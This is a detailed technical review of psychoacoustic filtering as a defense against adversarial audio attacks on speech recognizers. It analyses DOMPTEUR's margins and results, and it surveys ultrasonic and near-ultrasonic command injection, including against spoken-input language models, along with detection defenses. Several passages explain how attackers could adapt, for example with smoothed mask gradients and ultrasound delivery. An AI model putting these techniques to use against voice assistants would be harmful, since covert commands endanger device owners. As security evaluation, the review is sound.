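In the main experiments, however, the band runs from 200 to 7,000 Hz, so the filter removes 1,200 of the 8,000 Hz, or 15%. A filter that kept only the stated range of the voice would have removed 41%. Eisenhofer and colleagues chose the wider band by a grid search. They trained recognizers with many combinations of cut-offs and picked the combination that gave the fewest errors on ordinary speech, without considering resistance to attacks.

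The result is unsurprising because a range of 300 to 5,000 Hz leaves out part of the voice. Consonants such as "s" and "f" have much of their energy above 5,000 Hz, and the fundamental frequency of a deep voice is near 100 Hz. People can understand speech without these parts, as they do on the telephone, but a recognizer can make good use of them.

The band-pass filter is therefore a weaker defense than the psychoacoustic filter. An attacker who knows the cut-offs can keep the perturbation between them and still use 85% of the original range. A narrower band would leave the attacker less room but would also remove more speech. Within the band, only the psychoacoustic filter distinguishes what people can hear from what they can't.

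### Training on filtered speech

After filtering, many bins hold one fixed, very low value, and the pattern of these bins changes from frame to frame. A network trained on ordinary recordings has never received input like this, because real recordings always have some energy in every bin, from breath, room echo or the microphone's own noise. This may be part of why the standard Kaldi model was less accurate on filtered speech.

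Eisenhofer and colleagues therefore trained a new model for each setting, using Kaldi's standard procedure and the same *Wall Street Journal* recordings as Schönherr and colleagues. Because training is partly random, they repeated it three times per setting and reported the best model. Training takes most of the computing time, and the filters add hardly any. They suggest that developers might shorten training by adapting an existing model, but they did not try this.

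A second purpose of training on filtered speech is to keep the network from learning to rely on faint components, by removing them from all its training data. To check this, Eisenhofer and colleagues switched the psychoacoustic filter off and gave unfiltered recordings to a model trained with both filters. Its accuracy fell only slightly, far less than that of the ordinary model in the reverse test. They conclude that the model had learned to ignore the inaudible parts.

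That is a fair reading for ordinary speech, but it doesn't follow that the model would also ignore a perturbation in those parts if someone left the filter out. Natural faint sounds may be harmless, but training didn't make the network insensitive to carefully computed ones, so those may still do harm. The protection comes from applying the filter during use, as the published code does.

### How this differs from compressing the input

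A simpler defense puts a filter or an MP3 encoder in front of a recognizer without changing the recognizer. Developers could quickly add this to any existing system. The encoder differs slightly from the mask because it stores masked components coarsely and doesn't have to delete them. How much it discards depends largely on the bitrate, the number of bits it can use for each second of sound.

Andronic, Kürzinger and colleagues (2020) tested this defense in *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition*. They trained one end-to-end recognizer on about 130 hours of uncompressed English speech, and three more on MP3 versions of the same speech at 128, 64 and 24 kilobits per second. The recognizer trained on uncompressed speech represents an unchanged model. The untargeted attack shifted every feature in a single step, by a fixed amount, in whichever direction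 increased the error. The researchers then converted the altered features back into sound and compressed it at a very low bitrate, 24 kilobits per second.

The error rates here are percentages of wrong characters, not wrong words. The model trained on uncompressed speech got 17.8% of characters wrong on unaltered recordings and 70.5% on the altered features. Converting the features back into sound lowered the error rate to 62.2%, and MP3 compression then lowered it to 57.4%, so compression accounts for less than half of the improvement. For the three models trained on MP3 speech, compression lowered the rate by a similar amount, 5 to 7 percentage points.

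These attacks are a poor test of whether removing inaudible sound helps. The researchers made no attempt to hide the perturbations, most of which were stronger than the speech. They also did not account for the final compression when designing the attack, so its success rate is weak evidence of how well an attacker who knew about the encoder would do.

The experiment is more informative about the need for retraining. Andronic and colleagues also added ordinary noise to the recordings. With noise 30 dB below the speech, the model trained on uncompressed speech got 18 to 19% of characters wrong, hardly more than without noise. Compressing the same recordings raised this to between 25 and 29%. The model trained on speech at the matching bitrate got 20.2% of characters wrong on compressed recordings without added noise. The difference in noise makes the comparison inexact, but training on compressed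 speech seems to have avoided most of the loss. A low-pass filter, which removes only high frequencies, would create a similar mismatch for a model trained on the full frequency range.

Attackers can also adapt to an encoder. In *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), Carlini and Wagner attacked a recognizer with an MP3 step in front of it. Gradient methods rely on calculating how a small change in the recording affects the output, and MP3 compression has no convenient formula for this. They therefore calculated the gradient as if the encoder left the sound unchanged. Individual steps were often wrong, but the errors averaged out over many steps. The resulting attacks survived compression, but with about 15 dB more distortion.

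Such preprocessing differs less from the system built by Eisenhofer and colleagues than they suggest. In their view, preprocessing merely destroys the perturbations of attackers who don't expect it, while their own system confines all attackers to audible sound. But an ordinary model behind the same mask would also receive nothing from the deleted bins, and in Carlini and Wagner's experiment, an attacker had to add 15 dB more noise to get past an encoder in front of an unchanged model. Retraining clearly improves accuracy. Without it, a margin that deletes audible parts of every sentence would probably cause too many recognition errors.

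The difference also matters for anyone who wants to use the filter with another recognizer. The published code includes a separate program that reads audio files and writes filtered ones, but converting a filtered spectrogram back into sound partly undoes the filtering. Because frames overlap, neighbouring bins are not independent, and when the sound is analysed again, some energy appears in bins that the mask had set to zero. *Auditory Time-Frequency Masking* (Necciari, Balazs and colleagues, 2012) reports that, with a related transform, deleted components reappeared when the reconstructed sound was analysed. Removing about half the components of a clarinet note also made its onset audibly noisy. This kind of noise wouldn't bother users, who never hear the filtered version, but a recognizer that takes audio files as input would get some energy in bins that should be zero.

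## Which inaudible attacks can still get through?

The filter by Eisenhofer and colleagues guarantees only that the acoustic network receives no components that the hearing model counts as inaudible. They conclude from this design that the filter forces attackers to put their perturbations in the audible range, but an audible component can still carry a change that is too small to hear. The guarantee also assumes that the model matches the listener's ears and that the microphone recorded the same sound that reached them.

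### Small changes to loud components

Suppose a bin of the original recording has a level of 60 dB and a masking threshold of 45 dB, and an attacker adds a perturbation of 44 dB to it. The perturbation is below the threshold, so the hearing model classifies it as inaudible. But the filter checks the sum of the recording and the perturbation, which exceeds the limit even with a margin (Φ) of 12 dB, so the filter passes the whole sum to the network.

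The sum of the original and the perturbation can be louder or quieter than the original. A level of L decibels corresponds to an amplitude proportional to 10^(L/20), so a perturbation 16 dB weaker than the original has 16% of its amplitude. If the two waves rise and fall together, the amplitude grows to 116% and the level rises by 1.3 dB. If they oppose each other, the amplitude shrinks to 84% and the level falls by 1.5 dB. Other alignments give changes in between, such as a rise of 0.1 dB when the waves are a quarter of a cycle apart.

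The same reasoning gives a general bound. A bin that passes the filter is more than Φ decibels above its threshold H, and a perturbation that the model calls inaudible is at most at H. The perturbation is therefore at least Φ decibels weaker than the bin. The change is largest when the bin is just above H + Φ and the perturbation is exactly at H:

$$\Delta L = 20\log_{10}\left(1 \pm 10^{-\Phi/20}\right)$$

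| Margin Φ | Largest change in amplitude | Largest rise | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 100% | +6.0 dB | complete cancellation |
| 6 dB | 50% | +3.5 dB | −6.0 dB |
| 12 dB | 25% | +1.9 dB | −2.5 dB |
| 14 dB | 20% | +1.6 dB | −1.9 dB |

These figures are calculated from the filter's rule, not measured, and do not come from *DOMPTEUR*. They suggest that a margin, besides making attackers use louder components, also helps by deleting the bins where an inaudible perturbation would make the most difference.

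The bound describes the bin before the filter applies its mask, and near the limit the mask can greatly enlarge a small change. A slight drop can make the filter delete a bin just above the limit, and a slight rise can make it pass a bin just below at full strength. If the thresholds stay fixed and Φ is 12 dB, a perturbation at H can change whether the filter keeps any bin that is about 9.5 to 13.9 dB above its threshold. With no margin, it can do this to nearly any bin less than 6 dB above its threshold. A larger margin narrows this range, but each switch still replaces a real level with the filter's fixed minimum, or the reverse.

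An attacker can't choose all these changes freely. Frames overlap, so a change to one bin also affects its neighbours, and the perturbation slightly shifts the thresholds. But a second of speech contains thousands of bins, and many small changes may add up.

### Would a listener notice a change of 2 dB?

The just noticeable difference is the smallest change in level that a listener can reliably detect. Conroy and Kidd (2021), in *Uncertainty about amplitude eliminates negative masking in a pure-tone amplitude discrimination experiment*, point out that detecting such a change is essentially the same task as detecting a masked sound, with the original tone as the masker and the added amplitude as the sound to detect. Within a single bin, the masking threshold and the just noticeable difference therefore describe the same limit.

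Under good conditions, listeners can hear small differences in level. In *Dissociation of Detection and Discrimination of Pure Tones following Bilateral Lesions*, listeners with normal hearing needed a difference of 1.6 to 1.7 dB to tell pure tones apart. In *Auditory Time-Frequency Masking for Spectrally and Temporally Maximally-Compact Stimuli*, which used very short sounds, four listeners needed increases in intensity equivalent to 1.3 to 2.5 dB.

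By this standard, some masking models are too lenient. To raise a tone by 1.6 dB, an attacker has to add a wave about 14 dB weaker than the tone. The formula Qin and colleagues used allows a perturbation only 8.4 dB weaker than a 1,000 Hz tone. That could raise the tone by 2.8 dB or lower it by 4.2 dB, which the listeners with normal hearing would probably have noticed. So part of the gap between audible components and audible changes exists only in the model. The 1.3 dB shift in the first example could more plausibly go unheard, and the largest shifts at Φ = 12 are borderline.

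Changes in level are harder to hear in speech than in isolated tones. Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer (2019), in *Discrimination of Gain Increments in Speech-Shaped Noises*, amplified single frequency bands, most of them an octave wide, for 38 people with hearing impairment. The just noticeable difference was 2.8 dB, excluding the lowest band. *Discrimination of Gain Increments in Speech* used recorded sentences and found that hearing-impaired listeners needed larger increases in narrower bands and at higher frequencies. A spectrogram bin is far narrower than an octave and lasts a fraction of a second. People with normal hearing may do better than these participants, but they would probably still miss a 2 dB change in one bin of running speech. It is much less certain that they would miss thousands of such changes at once.

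These experiments also let people compare two sounds, but someone who overhears an attack doesn't have the original. Qin and colleagues tested both situations with people recruited online, using perturbations designed to stay under the masking threshold. When participants heard a single clip and were asked whether it contained any noise, 23% said yes for the altered recordings and 19% for the originals, a difference that was not statistically significant. They noticed some of the changes when they could compare an altered recording with its original, calling the two identical 76% of the time, compared with 85% for pairs that really were identical.

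### Why the original hiding attack failed

Eisenhofer and colleagues tested the original psychoacoustic hiding attack against recognizers with the filter, and it never produced the target sentence. They had expected this, because the filter removes the parts of the sound that the attack uses.

This result counts against the idea that small changes to loud components are enough for an attack to succeed. The hiding attack gives more weight to bins with high thresholds, which often include the loud components that pass the filter. Some of its changes should have reached the network, but they were not enough. However, the attack was not designed for the filter and may have made many of its changes in bins that the filter then deleted.

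The team's filter-aware attack, by contrast, takes the filter into account, but its description includes no requirement that the perturbation stay below the masking threshold of the original recording. Eisenhofer and colleagues report no attack that does both. Researchers could test this combination by adding Qin and colleagues' penalty to the filter-aware attack and measuring how often it still succeeds at each margin.

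Whether inaudible attacks can get through probably depends on the filter's margin, Φ. At Φ = 12, the filter-aware attack rarely succeeded even though it could add any amount of noise, so an attacker limited to inaudible changes would probably fail. At Φ = 0, the unrestricted attack succeeded with every recording, and nobody has shown that a filter with no margin forces attackers to make audible changes.

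### Whose ears, and at what volume?

The filter relies on an assumed playback level, which may be wrong. Suppose it sets a recording's loudest bin to 95 dB, but the owner plays the recording so quietly that this bin reaches only 65 dB. Every sound is then 30 dB quieter than the filter's estimate. The filter might put a faint 1,000 Hz component during a pause at 20 dB. That is well above the threshold in quiet, which is about 3 dB at this frequency, so the component passes even at Φ = 12. But its level in the room is −10 dB, so nobody hears it.

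The error matters less near loud components, because a masker and the sounds it hides become quieter together. It matters most in pauses and at frequencies where speech has little energy, because the threshold in quiet determines what the filter keeps there. Room noise has a similar effect. If an attack arrives as a file, the filter can't account for a fan running near the person who later plays it. A microphone in the same room would also pick up the fan, which raises the computed thresholds.

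Volume also affects how noticeable small changes to loud components are. According to *Tuning of Human Modulation Filters Is Carrier-Frequency Dependent*, the just noticeable difference for pure tones steadily shrinks as the sound gets louder. Someone listening at low volume is therefore less likely to notice that a component has become a decibel or two stronger.

Hearing thresholds also vary among people with normal hearing. Conroy and Kidd tested three men aged between 20 and 30, who first detected a brief 1,000 Hz tone at −1.8, 1.3 and 11.3 dB. That 13 dB range is larger than the margin Eisenhofer and colleagues recommend. The least sensitive man would miss sounds up to about 8 dB above the standard threshold, but a filter with no margin would treat them as audible and keep them. Many older people have lost far more than 8 dB of sensitivity at high frequencies, while the band-pass filter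 in *DOMPTEUR* keeps everything up to 7,000 Hz. A developer could raise the margin to protect people with poorer hearing, but the filter would then remove more of the speech the recognizer needs.

The hearing model also leaves out temporal masking, which makes faint sounds inaudible to everyone just after a loud one. When a loud vowel ends, the computed threshold can drop in the next frame, while the listener's ear may need several frames to recover. During the pause, the filter may then pass a component that no one can hear. Adding temporal masking to the model would let the filter remove such components, but it would also delete some natural speech, such as quiet consonants after loud vowels.

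A margin helps in all these cases because it covers errors up to its own size. With Φ = 12, the filter still removes everything below the threshold in quiet if playback is up to 12 dB softer than assumed. With a margin of zero, the filter can keep sounds that are inaudible over a quiet loudspeaker or to a listener with age-related hearing loss.

### Silent in the air, audible in the recording

A different kind of attack avoids the filter by using ultrasound, sound above about 20,000 Hz, which is too high for people to hear. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) showed that ultrasound can deliver a voice command that a device records as ordinary speech.

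The attack depends on an imperfection in microphones and their amplifiers. Besides a part proportional to the sound pressure, the electrical signal contains a small part proportional to the square of the pressure. Squaring a mixture of tones creates new frequencies, including the differences between the original ones. Two tones at 25,000 and 27,000 Hz, for example, produce a weak signal at 2,000 Hz inside the device, although the air contains no sound at that frequency. If the attacker shapes the ultrasound suitably, the difference frequencies together form a spoken command. Zhang and colleagues confirmed the effect for single tones with the two common types of microphone, and then tested spoken commands.

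Devices normally contain an analog filter that blocks ultrasound before they digitize the signal, but by then the microphone has already created a copy of the command in the speech range. The psychoacoustic filter and the band-pass filter then receive what looks like a voice at normal speaking frequencies, compute thresholds from it and pass its stronger components. Recordings for speech recognition contain nothing above 8,000 Hz, so they do not preserve the ultrasound that could have revealed the attack. In their introduction, Eisenhofer and colleagues cite *DolphinAttack* as evidence that audio can carry information people don't hear, but their filter can't remove information that arrives this way.

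Zhang and colleagues tested 16 kinds of device with seven speech recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now and Alexa. Among other things, they started a FaceTime call on an iPhone, switched a phone to airplane mode and manipulated the navigation system of an Audi. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (Song and Mittal, 2017) described an attack based on the same principle. Neither attack needs an adversarial example, because the recognizer correctly transcribes a command that the device picks up but people can't hear.

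Later attacks need less special equipment. *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)* (Xia, Chen and Xu, 2023) demonstrated attacks just below the ultrasonic range. According to the *NUIT* project page, the attacks use frequencies between 16,000 and 20,000 Hz, which ordinary loudspeakers can play, and a device's own loudspeaker can play the attack to its microphone. Children can still hear some of these frequencies, which is why Zhang and colleagues had avoided the range between 18,000 and 20,000 Hz. *Sirens' Whisper* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also used near-ultrasound against language models that take spoken input, and listeners could not tell the attack from background sound alone.

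Ultrasound can also carry adversarial perturbations. In *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) wanted to change a recognizer's transcription while its owner is speaking. Plain ultrasonic commands did not work for this. A commercial recognizer got 10.8% of the characters wrong on average when four smartphones recorded the commands alone, but up to 96% when someone spoke at the same time. The researchers therefore used knowledge of the recognizer's internals to compute perturbations that change the transcription of whatever the owner says. They report success from up to ten metres away.

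An attacker who uses ultrasound does not have to limit the loudness of the recovered perturbation, because no one nearby hears it. Psychoacoustic filtering, however, assumes that a strong perturbation in the recording is also a loud sound in the room. A larger margin may make an ultrasound attack harder to compute, but it doesn't make the attack audible.

Defenses against ultrasound therefore can't rely on whether the recorded sound is audible. Zhang and colleagues propose microphones that suppress ultrasound and circuits that cancel the recovered command. They also found that a classifier could distinguish recovered commands from normal recordings, so software may help. *SUAD* (2025) describes a phone that continuously plays its own ultrasonic signal, which its owner can't hear. When an ultrasonic attack arrives, the two signals mix in the microphone and produce noise in the speech range,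 which garbles the command.

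## What happens when the attacker knows about the filter?

Eisenhofer and colleagues built an attack designed to account for the filter and ran it on recognizers with seven margins. The attack succeeded on all 50 recordings with no margin and on two with a margin of 12 dB.

### How the attack passes through the filter

The team started with the attack by Schönherr and colleagues but left out its psychoacoustic hiding. At each step, the attack computes the gradient, which gives how a small increase in each value of the recording would change the gap between the network's output and the desired one. It then changes the recording slightly to narrow that gap.

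With the filter in place, the gradient has to pass through two more operations. For the band-pass filter, the program sets the gradient to zero at all frequencies outside the band. For the psychoacoustic filter, it multiplies the gradient by the same mask that the filter applies to the sound:

$$\nabla_S = \nabla_T \odot M$$

Here ∇_T is the gradient for the filtered spectrogram and ∇_S the gradient for the unfiltered one. Deleted bins get a gradient of zero, so the attack optimizes only the bins that reach the network.

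Eisenhofer and colleagues used 50 recordings of 4.1 to 5.7 seconds from a standard *Wall Street Journal* test set. The target was always "send secret financial report", which requires about 4.8 phones per second. They chose recordings and a target that were easy to attack, so that differences in difficulty would not obscure the effect of the filter. Each recognizer had a band-pass filter from 200 to 7,000 Hz. An attack counted as successful only if the transcription matched the target exactly.

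They attacked each recording four times, for up to 2,000 steps, with learning rates of 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. (One row of their results gives 0.01 instead of 0.1, presumably a misprint.) A lower learning rate means smaller steps, which tend to add less noise, but the attack more often gets stuck where no small change helps, even if a larger one would. For each recording, they kept the successful example with the least noise.

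| Recognizer and attack | Successes | Mean SNRseg | Least noisy success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Kaldi, without hiding | 50/50 | 5.80 dB | 14.44 dB |
| Plain Kaldi, with hiding | 37/50 | 8.71 dB | 18.50 dB |
| Filter, Φ = 0 | 50/50 | 3.36 dB | 10.63 dB |
| Filter, Φ = 3 | 50/50 | 0.85 dB | 8.31 dB |
| Filter, Φ = 6 | 46/50 | −4.71 dB | 5.53 dB |
| Filter, Φ = 9 | 27/50 | −7.14 dB | 3.23 dB |
| Filter, Φ = 12 | 2/50 | −15.62 dB | −13.56 dB |
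| Filter, Φ = 13 | 2/50 | −13.71 dB | −11.73 dB |
| Filter, Φ = 14 | 0/50 | none | none |

Up to a margin of 12 dB, the attack needed more noise as the margin grew, and from 6 dB it also began to fail on some examples. The mean noise levels include only the successful examples.

The last column matters because attackers can usually choose the recording. With a margin of 9 dB, the attack failed on almost half the recordings, and the average success had more noise than speech. But the least noisy success had an SNRseg of 3.23 dB, about the same as the average with no margin, and an attacker who needs only one working file would use that one. With a margin of 12 dB, the attacker no longer had this option, because even the least noisy success had 16.8 dB more noise than the one at 9 dB.

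### Where the 24.33 dB comes from

Eisenhofer and colleagues summarize their result as an average of 24.33 dB of added perturbation. This number is the difference between two averages, 8.71 dB for the hiding attack on plain Kaldi and −15.62 dB for the filter-aware attack at Φ = 12:

$$8.71 - (-15.62) = 24.33$$

The average at Φ = 12 comes from only two examples, with SNRseg values of −13.56 and −17.69 dB. If one of them had failed, the headline figure would have been 22.27 or 26.40 dB. The same calculation at Φ = 13, also with two examples, gives 22.42 dB. The stricter filter appears to force attackers to add less noise, almost certainly because the samples are so small.

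The team also writes that the perturbations have on average ten times as much energy as the original, but an SNRseg of −15.62 dB corresponds to a ratio of about 36. Even so, the noise did not necessarily drown out the speech throughout, because SNRseg weights a nearly silent pause as heavily as a loud vowel.

With no margin, the rise is much smaller, at 5.35 dB compared with the hiding attack and 2.44 dB compared with the attack without hiding. This setting most closely matches the idea of restricting a recognizer to what people can hear, and its effect on the amount of noise was modest.

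The attack without hiding is the fairer baseline for measuring the filter's effect. The filter-aware attack does not use hiding either, so the two differ mainly in the recognizer they attack, and both succeeded on all 50 recordings at Φ = 0. The hiding attack succeeded on only 37, so comparing it with the filter-aware attack mixes the filter's effect with those of a different method and a different set of recordings. That comparison is still relevant to how much noise an attacker has to add relative to the stealthiest attack on an undefended system, but SNRseg is a poor measure of this because the hiding attack is designed to put its noise where people will not hear it.

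The rise at Φ = 12 is 21.42 dB against the fairer baseline. This still overstates the filter's effect, because the examples come from different learning rates. On plain Kaldi, the smallest rate succeeded on every recording and added the least noise. At Φ = 12, only the two largest rates produced any successes, and large rates add more noise with or without a filter. The table gives the number of successes out of 50 and their mean SNRseg in decibels.

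| Learning rate | Plain Kaldi, without hiding | Φ = 0 | Φ = 6 | Φ = 9 | Φ = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50 (5.80) | 31 (6.03) | 10 (1.21) | 4 (1.50) | 0 |
| 0.1 | 50 (2.15) | 38 (3.74) | 22 (−0.68) | 10 (−1.31) | 0 |
| 0.5 | 49 (−8.54) | 48 (−3.78) | 42 (−7.74) | 20 (−8.69) | 1 (−13.56) |
| 1 | 50 (−13.68) | 49 (−7.44) | 43 (−10.99) | 23 (−11.98) | 1 (−17.69) |

At a learning rate of 1, the attack on plain Kaldi already had an SNRseg of −13.68 dB, and the single success at Φ = 12 was only 4.01 dB noisier. At a rate of 0.5, the difference was 5.02 dB. So about 4.5 dB of the 21.42 dB is the difference between the filtered recognizer and plain Kaldi at equal learning rates, and the other 16.9 dB comes from the larger steps. This split is rough because it compares single recordings with averages over about 50.

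At Φ = 12, the two smaller learning rates failed in all 100 runs, so the attacker had reason to take larger steps. The filter did make the attack much harder. But the size of the noise depends heavily on how this program searches, and a better search might succeed with far less noise.

With no margin (Φ = 0), the successful examples at each learning rate had less noise on average than those on plain Kaldi. This doesn't prove that the filter helped the attacker, because the successes at small rates may have been on the easier recordings. It does suggest why the overall average was worse: the smallest rate failed on 19 recordings, and for those the team had to use noisier examples made with larger steps.

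### Other recordings and other targets

An attacker can also start from audio other than speech. Eisenhofer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50 recordings of birdsong and 50 of music, again keeping the least noisy successful attack for each one.

| Recognizer and attack | Birdsong: successes | Birdsong: mean SNRseg | Music: successes | Music: mean SNRseg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Kaldi, without hiding | 50/50 | 11.83 dB | 45/50 | 23.26 dB |
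| Plain Kaldi, with hiding | 5/50 | 17.76 dB | 3/50 | 28.06 dB |
| Filter, Φ = 0 | 50/50 | 9.58 dB | 50/50 | 26.35 dB |
| Filter, Φ = 6 | 31/50 | −2.15 dB | 45/50 | 16.03 dB |
| Filter, Φ = 12 | 5/50 | −12.25 dB | 3/50 | 1.94 dB |

The results resemble those for speech. The noise rose by 24.08 dB for birdsong and 21.32 dB for music between plain Kaldi without hiding and Φ = 12, though these averages again come from very few examples. The team used the attack without hiding as the baseline for the losses it reported here, whereas its headline figure for speech uses the attack with hiding.

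Music is the more worrying case, because a listener may blame strange sounds in a song on the recording or the loudspeaker. With no margin, the filter gave no protection by these measures. The attack succeeded on all 50 pieces, compared with 45 on plain Kaldi, and the successful examples had 3.09 dB less noise on average. Even at Φ = 12, the three successful examples had slightly less noise than music on average. Eisenhofer and colleagues attribute the higher ratios of music to noise to the fact that loudness varies more within music, and report that the absolute amount of added noise was similar in the other recordings. This is plausible, but the same amount of noise may also be easier to overlook in loud music than in a quiet sentence.

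Even without the filter, the hiding attack rarely worked on birdsong or music, succeeding five times on birdsong and three times on music. An attacker who insisted on hiding the perturbation therefore did better with speech in this experiment.

The length of the target also affects how much noise the attack adds. Eisenhofer and colleagues took sentences of various lengths from the *Wall Street Journal* recordings and set target rates from 1 to 20 phones per second, with 20 attacks at each rate and up to 1,000 steps per attack. The noise generally increased with the rate, then levelled off beyond about 12 phones per second. They concluded that the rate of 4.8 in their main experiment was adequate.

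This test used only Φ = 0 (no margin), however, so it doesn't show how target length affects the attack at Φ = 12. An attacker might do better at that margin with a shorter command or a longer recording. "Open the door," for example, has about nine phones, or fewer than two per second in a five-second recording. If the trend at Φ = 0 holds at larger margins, such a command would need less noise than the one in the main experiment.

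### Why a frequency filter is not enough

To test the band-pass filter alone, Eisenhofer and colleagues switched off the psychoacoustic filter and attacked recognizers with six bands, using 20 recordings and up to 1,000 steps. The attack succeeded on 17 to 20 recordings when the band's upper limit was 5,000 or 7,000 Hz. When the upper limit was 3,000 Hz, it succeeded on 11 recordings with a lower limit of 300 Hz and on 12 with a lower limit of 500 Hz.

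The noise hardly changed, with the mean SNRseg staying between 7.27 and 8.45 dB for all six bands. The attack moved the perturbation into the frequencies that remained. A narrow band made some attacks fail, but those that succeeded were about as quiet as before. A band-pass filter therefore does little to make attacks audible.

Experiments with other defenses lead to a similar conclusion. In *FIRM*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2021) tried to detect attacks by transcribing every recording twice, once as it arrived and once after a filter that mostly removes high frequencies. Ordinary speech should give nearly the same text both times, so the system treats a recording as an attack if the transcriptions differ a lot.

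Detection was measured by the AUC, the area under a curve that plots detected attacks against false alarms. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine recording, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With a fixed filter, the AUC was 0.99 to 1.00 for three kinds of attack designed without taking the filter into account. One was the masking attack by Qin and colleagues, and the other two limited only the size of the perturbation.

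Tao and colleagues then adapted the masking attack and one of the other attacks to the filter. Each of the filter's output values depends on earlier outputs, so finding exact gradients takes a lot of computation. But the influence of earlier sound fades quickly, so they replaced the filter in the attack with an approximation that used only the current sample and the 20 before it. In tests on 100 recordings, the AUC fell to between 0.62 and 0.76. In the worst case, on DeepSpeech, the system detected 25% of attacks and falsely flagged 10% of genuine recordings. Before the attack was adapted, the system had detected 98% with 5% false alarms.

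Tao and colleagues describe how they constructed the adapted attacks but report no loudness measurements or listening test, so it is unclear whether the attacks became easier to hear. Their results show that knowing the filter helps an attacker avoid detection, but not how much extra sound this requires, which is the most important question for psychoacoustic filtering.

To counter this, they chose the filter's coefficients at random as it ran, and the AUC stayed at 0.96 or above even against adapted attacks. But they had to approximate the random filter as well, and they acknowledge that an attacker with a better model of it might succeed.

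*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) measured the extra sound. Its system also compares two transcriptions, one of the recording and one of a transformed copy, and the team tested five transformations. They attacked DeepSpeech with full knowledge of each transformation, and measured loudness as the perturbation's peak level relative to the recording's. For comparison, they gave the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room as roughly 31 dB.

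Without any defense, the perturbation was 45.3 dB below the recording. One of the transformations strongly reduces low and high frequencies, but the attacker needed to make the perturbation only 1.2 dB louder, at −44.1 dB, to get past it. The AUC fell to 0.45, which made the detector useless. Resampling the recording at a lower rate, which also discards high frequencies, forced the attacker to make the perturbation 12.6 dB louder.

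The most effective transformations rebuilt the speech from a coarse description of it. One reduces the spectrogram to a small number of bands, spaced roughly as people perceive pitch, and estimates a waveform from them. Another describes the speech with a simple model of the vocal tract. To bring the AUC below 0.5, the attacker had to make the perturbation louder than on the undefended system, by 30.2 dB for the spectrogram method and 28.6 dB for the vocal tract model.

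These systems detect attacks instead of restricting what the recognizer uses, and their decibel figures are not comparable with SNRseg. They still support part of the idea behind DOMPTEUR, because removing a fixed range of frequencies does little to hinder an informed attacker, while removing detail throughout the speech band can make the attack much louder.

For some tasks, attackers don't need to know about a frequency filter to defeat it. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) tested systems that identify the speaker, using attacks that only had to cause a mistake. Without an attack, the system was right 99.8% of the time. Under the stronger attacks with a fixed limit on the perturbation, its accuracy fell to about 0%, even with a low-pass or band-pass filter that the attacks didn't take into account. These results are a reason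 for caution about frequency filters, but they don't show how well the filters would work against targeted attacks on speech recognition.

### Was the attack strong enough?

Eisenhofer and colleagues gave the attacker several advantages. The attacker knew the whole system, fed files straight into it and had an easy target. The team expects attackers who see only the recognizer's output to need more noise, and suggests that a smaller margin might be enough when the attack has to travel through a room, but it tested neither claim.

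The attack program itself has weaknesses that these advantages do not make up for. The most important concerns the gradient. For a single bin, the filtered value is T = S · M, and M depends on S because the filter keeps a bin only if it is loud enough. The product rule gives

$$\frac{dT}{dS} = M + S\,\frac{dM}{dS}$$

The filter-aware attack uses the first term and leaves out the second, so it treats the mask as fixed. This is correct for tiny changes, because the mask is either 0 or 1 and changes only when the bin crosses the limit. Its derivative is therefore zero on either side of the limit. At the limit the mask jumps, so it has no ordinary derivative there.

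As a result, the attack gets no information about what would happen if a bin crossed the limit. Suppose a bin lies 1 dB below the limit, and passing it to the network would help produce the target. The gradient for that bin is zero, so it doesn't direct the program to raise the bin. Changes to neighbouring bins may spill over and push it across the limit, but only by chance. The larger the margin, the more bins the filter deletes and the less the gradient guides the attack.

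This could explain part of the fall in successes. On plain Kaldi, the learning rate hardly affected whether the attack worked, but at Φ = 6 the attack succeeded on 10 recordings with the smallest rate and 43 with the largest. Large steps can carry bins across the limit by accident, which small steps are less likely to do. The failures at high margins may therefore be due to a poor search as well as a lack of successful perturbations.

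Updating the mask doesn't fully solve the problem. The program by Eisenhofer and colleagues recalculates the hearing thresholds only at intervals, so between updates it uses thresholds from an earlier version of the recording. Even a newly computed mask shows only which bins pass now, but not which deleted bins would be worth raising.

Attackers can get around such jumps much as Carlini and Wagner did with MP3 compression, by replacing the exact operation with an approximation when they compute the gradient. For the mask, the approximation could be a curve that rises gradually from 0 to 1 around the limit, so that bins just below it get a useful gradient. An evaluation in *MUTE* (2026), a method for protecting voice recordings from misuse in talking-head videos, uses an approximate gradient for a spectrogram mask. *MUTE* also keeps its own perturbations in the speech band and the stronger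 parts of the signal, where they are more likely to survive filtering. An attacker facing a psychoacoustic filter would need a similar strategy.

Whether an attack works can depend on how good the approximation is. Hussain and colleagues first computed gradients as if their transformations left the recording unchanged. This defeated the frequency filter but not the two transformations that rebuild speech from a coarse description. When they programmed versions of these two that allowed more accurate gradients, the attack succeeded, but only with much louder perturbations. If they had stopped after the first attempt, both defenses would have seemed stronger than they were.

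Another weakness is that the noise figures may include noise the attack did not need. Hussain and colleagues lowered the limit on the perturbation by 20% each time their attack succeeded and kept searching for a quieter version. Eisenhofer and colleagues describe no such step and instead choose the least noisy of four runs. This can leave much unnecessary noise. In their own tests on plain Kaldi, a learning rate of 1 gave a mean SNRseg of −13.68 dB, although attacks on the same 50 recordings could succeed with much less noise, at 5.80 dB. The two successes at Φ = 12 came from large steps, so they may also contain a lot of unnecessary noise.

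The success counts are uncertain too. At Φ = 12, the attack succeeded on two recordings, one with each of the two larger learning rates. More runs with other settings might well have succeeded on others. At Φ = 14, the attack failed on all 50 recordings, but an attack with a true success rate of 6% would still fail on all 50 about one time in 22. The difference between two successes and none could easily be due to chance. Eisenhofer and colleagues caution that the attack might work with other recordings or targets, and they say researchers should study new attack strategies.

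Even a low success rate is a risk, because attackers can prepare and try many recordings in advance and need only one that works. The exact-match rule also counts a transcription with a single wrong word as a failure, though a voice assistant might still carry out the command.

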